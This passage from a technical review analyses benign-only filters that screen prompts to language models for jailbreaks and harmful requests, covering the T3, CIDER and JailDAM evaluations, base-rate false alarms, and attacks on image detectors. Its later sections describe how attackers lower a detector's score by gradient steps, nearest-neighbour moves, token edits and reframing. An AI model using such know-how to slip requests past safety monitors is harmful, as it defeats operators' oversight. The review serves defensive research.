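Another adapted detector, fDBD, had almost the opposite pattern. It uses a classifier that separates the benign prompts from synthetic text, and scores a prompt by its distance from the classifier's boundary. It reached 0.85 on MaliciousInstruct, higher than either version of T3, but only 0.29 on a set of harmful requests about computer code, where CIDER reached 0.89. Each detector did well on the harmful texts that happened to differ from the reference set in the way it measured, since neither had learned anything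 about harm.

Some of the failures may have come from harmful prompts in the reference set. The main text describes the set as containing nothing harmful, but the appendix lists a source that the main text omits, hh-rlhf, and the sample sizes suggest that it was included. The tests on harmful requests used 55,000 benign prompts (40,000 for fitting and 15,000 for testing), drawn equally from each source. Without hh-rlhf, the other three sources would have had to supply about 18,300 each. One of them, Dolly, has only about 15,000, which would be enough if four sources supplied 13,750 each.

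The hh-rlhf dataset includes conversations in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies. If some of those prompts entered the reference set, harmful questions would have close neighbours there, and other such prompts would appear among the benign test examples, where a high score counts as an error. Both effects would lower AUROC on sets such as BeaverTails. A cleaner reference set might therefore give better results, though it would still contain many short questions.

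### How much T3 owes to the batch

T3 did far better than CIDER on direct requests, even though one of T3's three encoders is the one CIDER used. Its other two encoders and its four statistics may each explain part of the gain. Two of those statistics, recall and coverage, depend on the other prompts in the batch.

Ganguly and colleagues tested the statistics separately on four sets, which included toxic text and a multilingual safety test.

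| Statistics used | Depend on the batch? | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and density | no | 0.95–0.97 | 21–35% |
| Recall and coverage | yes | 0.98–0.999 | 0.1–4% |
| All four | partly | at least 0.997 | 0.1–1.6% |

Without the two batch-dependent statistics, the filter still ranked most of the harmful texts above most of the benign ones, but it missed many more harmful texts when set to flag few benign ones. On RealToxicityPrompts, the share of harmful texts that passed rose from 1.6% with all four statistics to 21% with only precision and density, assuming FPR@95 measures this share.

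These tests seem to have been easier than the main ones. T3 with all four statistics had an FPR@95 of 1.6% on RealToxicityPrompts here, compared with 17% or 18% in the main results. The rows can still be compared with each other because they use the same data, but the absolute figures are probably too favourable.

Harmful prompts may be rare on a real service, and a toxic text alone among ordinary prompts will tend to have normal recall and coverage, like the lone attack in the circle example. If so, the row for precision and density gives a better estimate of how many get through. Based on that row, between 210 and 350 of 1,000 toxic texts spread over a day's traffic would pass the filter, compared with at most 16 based on the last row.

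Even that may be optimistic, because the precision-and-density filter fitted its density model to those numbers alone. The full version would add two normal-looking numbers from each encoder, which could make the whole list look more typical.

For direct harmful requests, the loss could be greater. The plain distances suggest that many of these requests lie well inside the region that benign prompts occupy. Such a request would have a precision of 1 and a normal density, so T3 would have little basis for detecting it without useful recall and coverage. T3's scores of 0.76 and 0.83 on MaliciousInstruct may therefore depend on how the researchers composed their batches.

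The available descriptions don't make clear whether T3 scored harmful prompts in the same batch as benign ones. The poster for T3 mentions testing on a mixture of the two. But ICICLE's guide to the software for Forte, the image method that T3 extends, includes example code that passes benign and unusual test images separately, and at one point scores unusual images by themselves. If the text experiments worked the same way, the requests in MaliciousInstruct had only one another as neighbours in the batch. Because they are short questions on similar themes, their balls would then be small and contain few benign examples, which is the easiest case for recall and coverage. Scoring each harmful prompt in a batch of several hundred benign ones would show how much the result depends on the makeup of the batch.

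T3's results also depend on its encoders. Ganguly and colleagues repeated the tests on abusive language with larger embedding models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and T3 did worse on every dataset. On OffensEval, the AUROC of the support vector version fell from 0.99 to 0.89 with the 4-billion model and 0.90 with the 8-billion one, while FPR@95 rose from 2% to about 40%. They cite these tests as evidence that T3's advantage comes from its method, because it still did better than the other detectors. But the drop is large, and it conflicts with a remark elsewhere in the appendix that T3 stayed strong with different encoders. If a single large encoder replaced all three small ones, T3 may have done worse because it had fewer encoders.

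### Harm or style?

Even the strong results on abusive language may come mostly from detecting the type of text rather than the abuse. In those tests the benign texts are instructions to an assistant, and the harmful ones are tweets, comments and sentence fragments. Tweets differ from instructions in length, spelling and tone, and they rarely ask an assistant to do anything, so a filter that only recognised tweets would catch nearly every harmful text in OffensEval and block almost no benign ones.

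Ganguly and colleagues took all their benign texts from the instruction collections, so the main experiments can't separate the effect of harm from that of style. Harmless tweets would make a fairer comparison, and several of the collections of abusive posts also contain harmless ones. If T3 scored both kinds similarly, its AUROC of 0.99 would mostly measure the difference between tweets and instructions.

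The paper shows that these methods detect a change of subject well, and that a text doesn't have to be harmful to be detected. The researchers used mathematical problems as the reference set and tested texts on unrelated topics such as philosophy, literature and cooking. Nearly every method did extremely well, and many came close to a perfect AUROC. CIDER was among the successful ones, though it had ranked harmful questions the wrong way round.

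A difference in subject could also explain T3's results in specialised fields, because a prompt about a company's hiring policy differs from everyday instructions whether or not it is harmful. On prompts that violate safety policies about computer code, cybersecurity, education, human resources and social media, T3 had an AUROC of at least 0.96, and above 0.99 in three of the five fields. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a consistent geometric signature, which separates it from normal language in any field. However, CIDER scored 0.89 on code and only 0.26 on MaliciousInstruct. Both sets contain harmful requests, so subject explains the gap more easily than a signature of harm does.

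The results across languages are harder to interpret. The researchers fitted T3 to 30,000 prompts from OpenAssistant and tested it on up to 800 harmful prompts in each language. On RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in many languages, the support vector version scored between 0.977 and 0.982 in all fourteen languages tested. Unfamiliar languages can't explain these high scores, since English scored 0.980. The paper attributes the uniformity to harm itself, which may be right. But the fourteen sets are versions of one collection, so they share a format that differs from OpenAssistant's, which would also produce similar scores in every language.

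The filter failed in one of the paper's tests, which compared closely matched texts. The hh-rlhf collection contains pairs of replies to the same conversation, with one reply marked as the one a person preferred. Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred replies as the reference set and tested whether the rejected ones looked unusual. T3 and every other method had an AUROC of about 0.5. The cosine similarity between preferred and rejected replies was above 0.95.

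The researchers plausibly blame the profanities in the preferred replies, but the paired replies also share a subject and a style. The experiment both removed the cues that separate tweets from instructions and added toxic text to the reference set, so it can't show which change hurt performance. People may also have labeled some replies as rejected because they were unhelpful, so even a perfect harm detector would not score 1.0.

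Some of T3's results are harder to explain by a difference in style. It scored 0.96 or 0.97 on AdvBench, even though AdvBench consists of instructions, like much of the reference set. It also scored 0.93 on OR-Bench, where the benign and harmful prompts came from the same benchmark. These results suggest that T3 can detect something besides the source of a text, though it is unclear from either test how much the other prompts in the batch contributed to the scores.

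### Disguised requests

Ganguly and colleagues tested HILL, a jailbreak method that disguises a harmful command as a student's question, for example by presenting it as part of a chemistry course. One might expect a benign-only filter to miss such questions because they resemble ordinary requests for an explanation.

T3 caught nearly all of the 46 HILL prompts it was tested on. It was fitted to 1,250 prompts from Dolly, and the test also included 250 other Dolly prompts. AUROC was 0.98 for both versions, and the FPR@95 of 4.35% seems to mean that 2 of the 46 attacks passed. With so few attacks, the result is compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 15%.

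The researchers suggest that HILL prompts express harmful intent in unusual ways, which moves them away from normal requests. The similar study framing that disguises all 46 prompts could also have this effect. If Dolly contains few questions with that framing, T3 could detect the framing without detecting the intent. One could test this by giving T3 harmless questions in the same form, such as a chemistry student asking how soap works. Low scores for those questions and high scores for the attacks would support the researchers' explanation.

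HILL's designers wrote its prompts to exploit language models' willingness to help with learning. The paper describes the prompts as attacks built to evade out-of-distribution detection, but the designers didn't adjust them to T3's scores. The test therefore gives some evidence about how T3 handles disguised requests, but none about how it handles an attacker who knows the filter.

A broader test used WildGuardMix, a collection in which each prompt is labelled for whether it is harmful and whether it is adversarial (written as an attack). On the human-labelled part, T3 did better than every other filter in the comparison, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.89 and an FPR@95 of 37% to 38%. The next best were CIDER, with an AUROC of 0.79, and PolyGuard, a trained classifier, with 0.78.

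However, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if either label applied. Blocking a harmless role-play written in the style of a jailbreak therefore counted as correct for T3, while a trained classifier that recognised the same prompt as harmless would have been marked wrong. This rule favours filters that react to a prompt's form, and it means the overall score doesn't show how many of the actually harmful prompts T3 caught.

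CIDER's score is informative here because its method is simple. It ranked the prompts in WildGuardMix in the right order but those in MaliciousInstruct in the wrong order. The form of a jailbreak often seems to make a prompt less similar to ordinary instructions, while a plainly worded harmful question remains similar to them. A benign-only filter can therefore catch an elaborately disguised request more easily than an undisguised one.

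### Distances in a model's hidden layers

All these experiments used text encoders. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports much better results for simple distances with embeddings from a hidden layer of LLaVA, a model that accepts both text and images. It used the k-nearest-neighbour distance with k = 3 and the Mahalanobis distance, with no harmful examples in the reference set.

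The researchers followed the test procedure of JailDAM, an earlier benign-only detector. They fitted their filters to 414 prompts from MM-Vet-v2, a benchmark of questions for models of this kind, and used the remaining fifth as benign test prompts. The harmful prompts came from the attack collections MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailbreakV-28K. For comparison, they repeated the test with embeddings from FLAVA, a separate encoder for text and images.

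| Embeddings | k-nearest-neighbour AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.964 | 0.994 |
| FLAVA | 0.887 | 0.977 |

Both filters beat JailDAM's AUROC of 0.955 when they used LLaVA's hidden layer, and the Mahalanobis filter also beat it with FLAVA. The advantage held for all three collections of attacks, and the Mahalanobis filter scored at least 0.99 on each when it used the hidden layer.

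Using hidden layers explains little of the gap between the two papers' Mahalanobis distance scores, so most of it must come from something else, probably the choice of prompts. In the T3 paper, Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.22 and 0.54 on direct harmful requests. It reached 0.977 with FLAVA, even though FLAVA is an encoder outside the protected model, like those T3 uses. Moving from FLAVA to LLaVA's hidden layer added less than 0.02.

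All the benign prompts in the LLaVA experiment came from one benchmark, and the attacks came from others. A narrow reference set makes almost any other collection look unusual. The attacks also have distinctive formats. FigStep, for instance, puts a harmful instruction in an image as text, which is rare in ordinary questions about photographs. The researchers also warn that tests with a single benign dataset may not represent real use.

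The same paper contains a better way to control for style, though the researchers used it for a different purpose. SGXSTest is a set of paired harmless and harmful prompts with almost identical wording. For example, one pair consists of a question about how to snipe the best deals on a shopping site and another about how to snipe a person there. Because the prompts in each pair share a topic and style, any consistent difference between the harmless and harmful groups is more likely to reflect harm. The researchers measured how far apart the two groups were at each layer of the model and found that the middle layers separated them best.

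These measurements required labels for the harmful prompts. They included a classifier trained to separate the two groups, which can find a small difference in any direction. A benign-only distance is computed without those labels and adds up differences in every direction, including those unrelated to harm. The pairs therefore show that the middle layers contain information about harm, but not that distance from benign examples can extract it. The pairs may also have influenced the benign-only experiment, since layer 16 is one of the middle layers that stood out in this analysis. If that is why the experiment used layer 16, its filters had some indirect help from harmful examples.

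## Why do benign-only filters block harmless requests that are merely unfamiliar?

Any kind of difference increases a request's distance from benign examples, so a harmless request can also be far from them if it covers a new subject, is in another language or has an unusual format. A better encoder may reduce this error, but it can't remove the main cause, which is that a benign-only filter measures only how unfamiliar a request is. To separate unfamiliar requests from harmful ones, it would also need to measure how harmful they are.

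### The missing half of the likelihood ratio

Let p(x | benign) be the density of benign requests at the embedding x, that is, how common such requests are among all benign ones. Let p(x | harmful) be the same for harmful requests. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a request with embedding x is harmful:

p(harmful | x) / p(benign | x) = [p(x | harmful) / p(x | benign)] × [p(harmful) / p(benign)].

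The last factor is the same for every request, so ranking requests by the first factor, the likelihood ratio, ranks them by how likely they are to be harmful. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule based on the same embedding catches more harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate.

A benign-only filter can estimate only the denominator of this ratio, p(x | benign). An appendix to *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* shows this for both of the usual distances. If the k-th nearest benign example is at distance r from the request, the ball around the request that reaches it has a volume proportional to rᵈ in d dimensions, so the estimated density of benign requests is proportional to 1/rᵈ. If benign embeddings follow a single Gaussian distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance equals −2 log p(x | benign) plus a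 constant. With either distance, the filter ranks requests by 1/p(x | benign).

This ranks requests in the same order as the likelihood ratio if harmful requests are spread evenly over the space, because p(x | harmful) is then the same everywhere. Weaker conditions can also be enough, but they all require two requests that are equally rare among benign ones to be equally common among harmful ones. A question about an orchid disease and a request for a nerve agent recipe may be equally rare in a collection of everyday instructions, but the nerve agent request is more common among harmful ones.

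Suppose the space has four regions of equal size, and the filter has an exact measure of how common benign requests are in each.

| Kind of request | Share of benign requests | Share of harmful requests | Likelihood ratio | Order of suspicion by the ratio | Order of suspicion by a benign-only filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | 90% | 5% | 0.06 | 4th | 4th |
| Short how-to questions | 8% | 60% | 7.5 | 2nd | 3rd |
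| Role-play prompts | 1.5% | 34.5% | 23 | 1st | 2nd |
| Specialist questions | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 | 3rd | 1st |

The benign-only filter treats specialist questions as the most suspicious, although they are no more common among harmful requests than among benign ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it blocks every specialist question and catches 0.5% of harmful requests, no better than blocking at random. At the same false-alarm rate, a filter that used the ratio would instead block a third of the role-play prompts and catch 11.5% of harmful requests.

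At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the difference in detection almost disappears, with the benign-only filter catching 35% of harmful requests and the ratio filter 38%. But the benign-only filter blocks all role-play prompts and all specialist questions, so specialists can't use the service at all, while the ratio filter never blocks them. The overall false-alarm rate doesn't show this difference.

More benign data wouldn't help in this example, since the filter already has the exact benign shares. It lacks the column for harmful requests, and estimating that requires harmful examples or a good guess about them.

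### JailDAM and the medical images

JailDAM (Nian et al., 2025) screens requests to models that accept both text and images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a shorter vector and then rebuilds the input from that vector. The network trains only on benign inputs, so it becomes good at rebuilding similar ones. JailDAM scores each request by its reconstruction error, the difference between the input and the rebuilt version, and treats a large error as suspicious. The autoencoder replaces stored examples, but the method still relies on the assumption behind distance-based filters that harmful requests will look unlike the benign ones used in training.

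*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* tested that assumption by changing the benign inputs. It trained JailDAM on 80% of MM-Vet, a set of general questions about images, and first tested it on the remaining 20% together with attacks from MM-SafetyBench. Then, without retraining the network, it added two kinds of harmless input that were not in the training data: questions about medical scans from VQA-RAD and plain text instructions from Alpaca.

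| Benign inputs in the test | AUROC | Precision (share of blocked inputs that are harmful) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet only | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MM-Vet, medical questions and text instructions | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

JailDAM still caught nearly all the attacks, but it now also blocked many harmless inputs. The average reconstruction error, which JailDAM treats as a sign of an attack, was 0.099 for familiar benign inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions about scans. Scores for the attacks and the medical questions overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could have admitted most of the medical questions and still blocked most of the attacks. The text instructions had lower errors and probably accounted for fewer of the wrongly blocked inputs.

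The fall in precision partly reflects the makeup of the test, because adding benign inputs gives a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. With ten times as many benign inputs and an unchanged false-alarm rate, precision would fall from 0.95 to about 0.65. AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of harmful to benign inputs, so its fall is better evidence. But it does depend on which benign inputs are included, and a test with more medical questions would probably have produced an AUROC below 0.71.

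The detection rate also fell slightly, even though new benign inputs can't affect it. If the attacks were the same in both tests, the researchers must have used a higher threshold in the second. The original threshold would then have caused at least as many false alarms as the higher one.

A broader training set didn't solve the problem. In the paper's main comparison, the researchers trained JailDAM on 1,000 benign inputs, most of them text instructions from Alpaca and OpenAssistant. The benign test inputs came from other collections, including the safe questions in XSTest and photographs with questions from VizWiz. JailDAM blocked 27% of the benign inputs and caught 71% of the harmful ones, with an AUROC of 0.79. The attacks also differed from those in the earlier tests, so unfamiliar benign inputs may not explain all of the result.

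The researchers also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions to see why JailDAM's original test had been so easy. In that test, the benign inputs and the attacks formed separate clusters. When the plot included all the available collections, the two classes overlapped substantially, and Alpaca's harmless text instructions overlapped with two of the attack sets.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

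Harmless requests can also be close to the boundary of what is safe, such as a question about how a poison works for a detective novel. OR-Bench collects such prompts, chosen because language models sometimes refuse them by mistake. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on it and reported an FPR@95 of 22% for the mixture version and 25% for the support vector version, compared with 69% to 98% for the older detectors they adapted from the image literature. They describe this as a 75% reduction in mistaken refusals.

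The test provides little evidence about unfamiliar requests, because the reference set also came from OR-Bench. Ganguly and colleagues took 5,000 of the benchmark's safe prompts, fitted T3 to 3,500 and tested it on the other 1,500, so the filter had already learned to treat this kind of borderline prompt as typical. An operator whose reference set contains everyday instructions instead could get a much higher false-alarm rate on the same prompts.

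The test may not have measured mistaken refusals. If these figures are miss rates, like the paper's others, T3 let through 22% to 25% of the toxic prompts. A direct test of over-blocking would fit T3 to everyday instructions, set the threshold on additional everyday instructions, and count how many of OR-Bench's safe prompts exceed it.

Ganguly and colleagues also tried giving the filter information about intent. They had a language model write a short safety analysis of each prompt, then put the analysis before the prompt and embedded the two together. This made T3 worse on OR-Bench, where the support vector version's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.86. They suggest that the analysis labelled some borderline prompts as unsafe, which moved their embeddings towards those of harmful prompts. If so, the language model's excessive caution would carry over to the filter.

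Other kinds of detector also have trouble with borderline prompts. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) studied a signal that requires no stored examples. At a layer about two thirds of the way through a language model, they computed the model's uncertainty about the next word at every position in the prompt, then measured how steadily it rose or fell across the prompt. They tested three families of open models. For harmful prompts, the uncertainty tended to fall in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma.

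The researchers first compared three sets of harmful requests with two sets of ordinary benign prompts. They then replaced the benign prompts with those from JailbreakBench, which are designed to resemble harmful requests.

| Model | Mean AUROC with ordinary benign prompts | Mean AUROC with JailbreakBench's benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.76 | 0.44 |

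JailbreakBench's harmless requests usually looked more suspicious than the harmful ones. The AUROC was lowest, at 0.09, for Llama with StrongREJECT's harmful prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. They call the result a diagnostic and don't expect a similar rise in false alarms in ordinary use, where most benign prompts are routine. That is reasonable for an average user but less reassuring for a novelist or a toxicologist, whose routine prompts may look like JailbreakBench's. The study didn't compare the signal with simple measures such as prompt length, which could explain part of both results.

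Ganguly and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that every safety method depends on its training data. They point out that trained classifiers lose accuracy in new fields, and that models trained on human preferences refuse too much outside the situations those preferences covered. The entropy study partly supports them, since its signal failed even though it didn't measure distance from benign examples. But a classifier trained on both benign and harmful requests may label an unfamiliar request either way, depending on where its boundary lies, while a benign-only filter tends to err towards blocking because unfamiliarity raises its score.

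### False alarms when attacks are rare

False alarms matter more on a real service than in these tests because harmful requests are usually a small share of the traffic. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the benign ones. It then blocks 950 harmful requests and 19,980 benign ones, so only 4.5% of the blocked requests are harmful.

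| Assumed false-alarm rate | Harmful requests blocked | Benign requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 950 | 159,840 | 0.6% |
| 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |

The filter in the middle row is 47.5 times as likely to block a harmful request as a benign one. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 98% of its blocks would be correct. But benign requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so about 21 of every 22 blocks are mistakes. The difference comes entirely from the last factor in Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful before the filter scores it.

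JailDAM's measured rates in the broader comparison would give a worse result. It caught 71% of harmful inputs and blocked 27% of benign ones. At those rates, it would correctly block about 700 requests and mistakenly block 270,000, so about one block in 400 would be correct.

If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a filter that detects 95% of them would need a false-alarm rate just below 0.1% for half its blocks to be correct. Raising the threshold that far would probably bring the detection rate well below 95%. More of the blocks would be correct if harmful requests were more common. If they made up 1% of requests, about a third of the blocks would be correct at a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate.

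The false-alarm rate can also be much higher for some users than the 2% average. Suppose 1% of benign requests come from a field missing from the reference set, and the filter blocks all of them but only 1% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is still about 2%, but half of the false alarms come from that one field. The overall rate can rise without any change to the filter, for instance when a hospital starts using a service whose reference set contains no medical questions.

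The harm from these mistakes depends on what happens after the filter flags a request. If the system refuses it, nearly 20,000 people have a legitimate request turned down. If the system instead sends it to a slower, more careful check, the same false-alarm rate may be acceptable, because that check handles about 2% of the traffic. Ganguly and colleagues suggest such a combination, with T3 screening out clear outliers and a reasoning model judging cases near the boundary. The second check can correct false alarms but can't catch harmful requests that the first filter admitted.

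### When a narrow application avoids the problem

Defenders of benign-only filters can reply that many services aren't meant to answer everything. The operator of a mathematics tutor, for example, may want to block harmless requests about cooking or philosophy. Ganguly and colleagues found that even simple filters can do this well with mathematical problems.

The likelihood ratio explains why the approach suits such a service. The filter now has to separate requests within the tutor's scope from all others, so p(x | out of scope) replaces p(x | harmful) in the ratio. Out-of-scope requests can be about almost anything, so they spread over the space much more evenly than harmful requests do. Ranking by 1/p(x | benign) gives the right order when that spread is even, and here it is nearly even. Out-of-scope requests may also be far more common than attacks, so a larger share of the blocks would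 be correct.

The operator still needs a reference set that covers the whole scope, including the ways real users write. A tutoring service whose filter was fitted only to textbook problems might block a pupil who asks for help in slang or sends a photograph of handwritten work. Collecting enough examples may be feasible for a small service, since T3's AUROC levelled off at about 0.90 with 1,000 benign examples. The scope also has to stay fairly stable, or the operator has to keep updating the reference set.

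A general assistant can't use this solution, because its users may legitimately ask about almost any subject. Its operator can add benign examples from each new field. For example, adding medical questions to JailDAM's training set would probably have prevented many of the false alarms on medical scans. But this also enlarges the region the filter treats as safe. If the operator adds harmless questions about poisons, harmful questions about poisons will have closer neighbours and lower scores. T3's test on OR-Bench may show this effect, since roughly a quarter of the toxic prompts seem to have passed when the reference set contained borderline prompts.

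A narrow scope doesn't solve the problem if harmful requests fit inside it. A mathematics tutor gets few dangerous questions, but a chemistry tutor must answer questions about reactions, and some of the answers could help someone make an explosive. With general instructions as its reference set, T3 caught most of the HILL attacks, which present harmful requests as study questions. A chemistry tutor's reference set would contain many genuine study questions, so the same attacks would probably look more typical.

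## How does adversarial shift in text differ from adversarial shift in images?

T3's method came from image detection, as did several of the detectors that Ganguly and colleagues compared it with. Results from more than a decade of attacks on image classifiers and detectors are a natural guide to how distance-based filters behave under attack, but they depend on a rule about what the attacker may change, and text has no equivalent rule.

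### A budget for each pixel

A computer usually stores an image as brightness values from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, which makes the smallest possible change 1/255. An attack on an image x adds a list of changes δ, and a perturbation budget ε limits each of them:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

With ε = 1/255, the attacker may make each pixel value one step brighter or darker. People can't see such a change, so researchers assume that an altered picture of a mailbox still shows a mailbox. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) includes this assumption in its definition of the problem, so nobody has to inspect the altered pictures. If pictures of mailboxes were unfamiliar to the detector before the attack, they count as unfamiliar afterwards, and a detector that accepts an altered one has made a mistake.

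Tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a detector's score because an image has so many values. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the score changes with value i, and let ε be the most that any value may change. An attacker who knows the detector can compute every gᵢ and move each value by ε in the helpful direction, which changes the score by roughly ε Σ|gᵢ|. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If |gᵢ| averages 0.1, moving each value by 1/255 of its range changes the score by about 3,072 × 0.1 / 255 = 1.2. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, takes repeated steps of this kind, recomputing the rates after each one and pulling back any value that has moved by more than ε.

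The budget is an experimental convention that keeps the correct answer the same and lets researchers compare detectors under equal conditions. Real attackers can ignore it and use a visibly different picture.

### Attacks on image classifiers and detectors

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked several kinds of classifier for handwritten digits, including a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new digit the label of the closest stored example. Its output doesn't change under most small alterations and then switches suddenly, so the rates gᵢ are nearly always zero and give the attacker no direction to follow. They therefore attacked a smoothed copy, in which every stored example z votes with weight exp(−‖z − x‖²). They allowed each pixel to change by a quarter of the range from black to white or slightly more, far above 1/255.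 In one experiment they tuned the attack until the target misclassified nearly all of 10,000 digits.

An attacker doesn't need the smoothing step against a filter that scores requests by k-nearest-neighbour distance. That distance changes gradually, so the attacker can lower it by moving the embedding straight towards the k-th neighbour.

Theoretical work on nearest neighbours has reached mixed conclusions. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows that a classifier with a fixed k loses all robustness wherever both labels can occur, as the number of stored examples grows without limit. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) mentions an opposing claim that such classifiers are naturally robust under certain assumptions, and found only four papers that had studied the question directly. Neither conclusion applies directly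 to a benign-only filter, because it doesn't vote between labels.

Chen and colleagues attacked detectors of unfamiliar images, which are closer to these filters. They altered unfamiliar images to look familiar and familiar ones to look unfamiliar, using ten steps and a budget of 1/255. The table shows three of the detectors they tested. One uses Mahalanobis distance in the hidden layers of an image classifier, although it also learned how to weight the layers from 1,000 unfamiliar images. OE+ODIN uses the confidence of a classifier trained to be unsure about a large collection of extra images. ALOE+ODIN is the defense Chen and colleagues propose. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the detector admits 95% of familiar ones.

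| Familiar images | Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Miss rate, no attack | Miss rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Mahalanobis | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.3% | 100% |
| | OE+ODIN | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| | ALOE+ODIN | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Mahalanobis | 0.89 | 0.33 | 31.0% | 89.8% |
| | OE+ODIN | 0.99 | 0.34 | 4.2% | 99.0% |
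| | ALOE+ODIN | 0.99 | 0.93 | 4.5% | 41.6% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Mahalanobis | 0.71 | 0.18 | 53.8% | 95.8% |
| | OE+ODIN | 0.90 | 0.20 | 47.6% | 99.5% |
| | ALOE+ODIN | 0.86 | 0.67 | 58.5% | 88.5% |

On both sets of photographs, an invisible change made the first two detectors rank familiar and unfamiliar images the wrong way round. These figures probably overstate what a person evading a request filter could achieve with the same budget, because Chen and colleagues also attacked the familiar images, which lowers AUROC and shifts the threshold that admits 95% of them. Someone trying to get harmful requests past a filter doesn't control other people's harmless requests.

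ALOE, the proposed remedy, is a form of adversarial training. At each training step, it searches within the budget for the most damaging version of every image, familiar or unfamiliar, and trains the network on those versions. It worked almost perfectly for traffic signs and well for CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 most unfamiliar images still passed as familiar when attacked.

Later detectors still perform worse under strong attacks. *RODEO* (2025) includes a test closer to a benign-only filter, in which the detector learns a single class of images and has to flag all others. On CIFAR-10, the detector's average AUROC was 0.87 without an attack and 0.69 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. AutoAttack lowered the AUROC for the hardest of the ten classes to 0.54, close to chance. A black-box attack, which doesn't use the detector's internals, lowered the average only to 0.86.

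*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.67 to 0.71 on CIFAR-100 under a 1,000-step attack. The attack limited the total length of the change δ to about 0.5 instead of limiting the change to each value. For comparison, changing each of an image's 3,072 values by 1/255 gives a length of 0.22.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) also uses adversarial training, but without a large extra collection of unfamiliar images. Li, Chang and Chen report that FPR@95, averaged over five attacks and one condition without an attack, was 14.9% lower than with the previous best method on CIFAR-10 and 17.7% lower on CIFAR-100. The worst result would be more informative than the average because an attacker can pick whichever attack works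 best.

In May 2026, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, still described leading image detectors as highly susceptible to attack. Their method, ROSS, works with detectors that have already been trained. It makes noisy copies of an image, scores each copy, and computes the median score M and the typical deviation from it, D. High scores mean familiar here, and T is the value that 95% of familiar images exceed. The final score is

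min(T, M) + max(0, M − T) × (1 + λ/D),

where λ sets the size of a bonus for stability. For example, with T = 5, M = 6 and λ = 1, an image with D = 0.5 scores 8, and a less stable one with D = 2 scores 6.5. The bonus relies on scores for unfamiliar images being more sensitive to noise. Instability is a fairly weak signal by itself, with an average AUROC of 0.70 on CIFAR-10 without an attack, compared with 0.84 for the median score.

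Stoica and colleagues report that ROSS scores up to 40 AUROC points higher than earlier methods under attack. They attribute this robustness partly to ROSS not using gradients (the rates gᵢ). That is a weak reason to expect protection, because Papernot and colleagues had already attacked a classifier that lacked useful gradients by smoothing it. Adding more noise made ROSS more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

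### What an attacker can change in text

An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter, but text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the attacker has to replace, add or remove whole tokens. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes four kinds of change, which are the first four in the table. Jailbreaks often use a fifth, reframing the entire request.

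| Change | "How do I pick a lock?" becomes | What it normally keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | "How do I pikc a lock?" | the recognisable words |
| Words | "How do I pick a padlock?" | most of the wording and meaning |
| Whole sentence | "What's the way to open a lock without its key?" | the meaning |
| Added phrase | the same question followed by a fixed string of nonsense | the original text |
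| Framing | "I'm training apprentice locksmiths. Which exercises should they start with?" | at most the aim |

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. Gradients are also harder to use than with images, because a small step away from a token's vector usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token. Some attacks take the step anyway and choose the nearest token, which may have a different meaning. Others use the gradient to estimate how each possible replacement would change the score, then try the most promising ones. An attacker who sees only scores can delete each word in turn to find which ones affect the score most.

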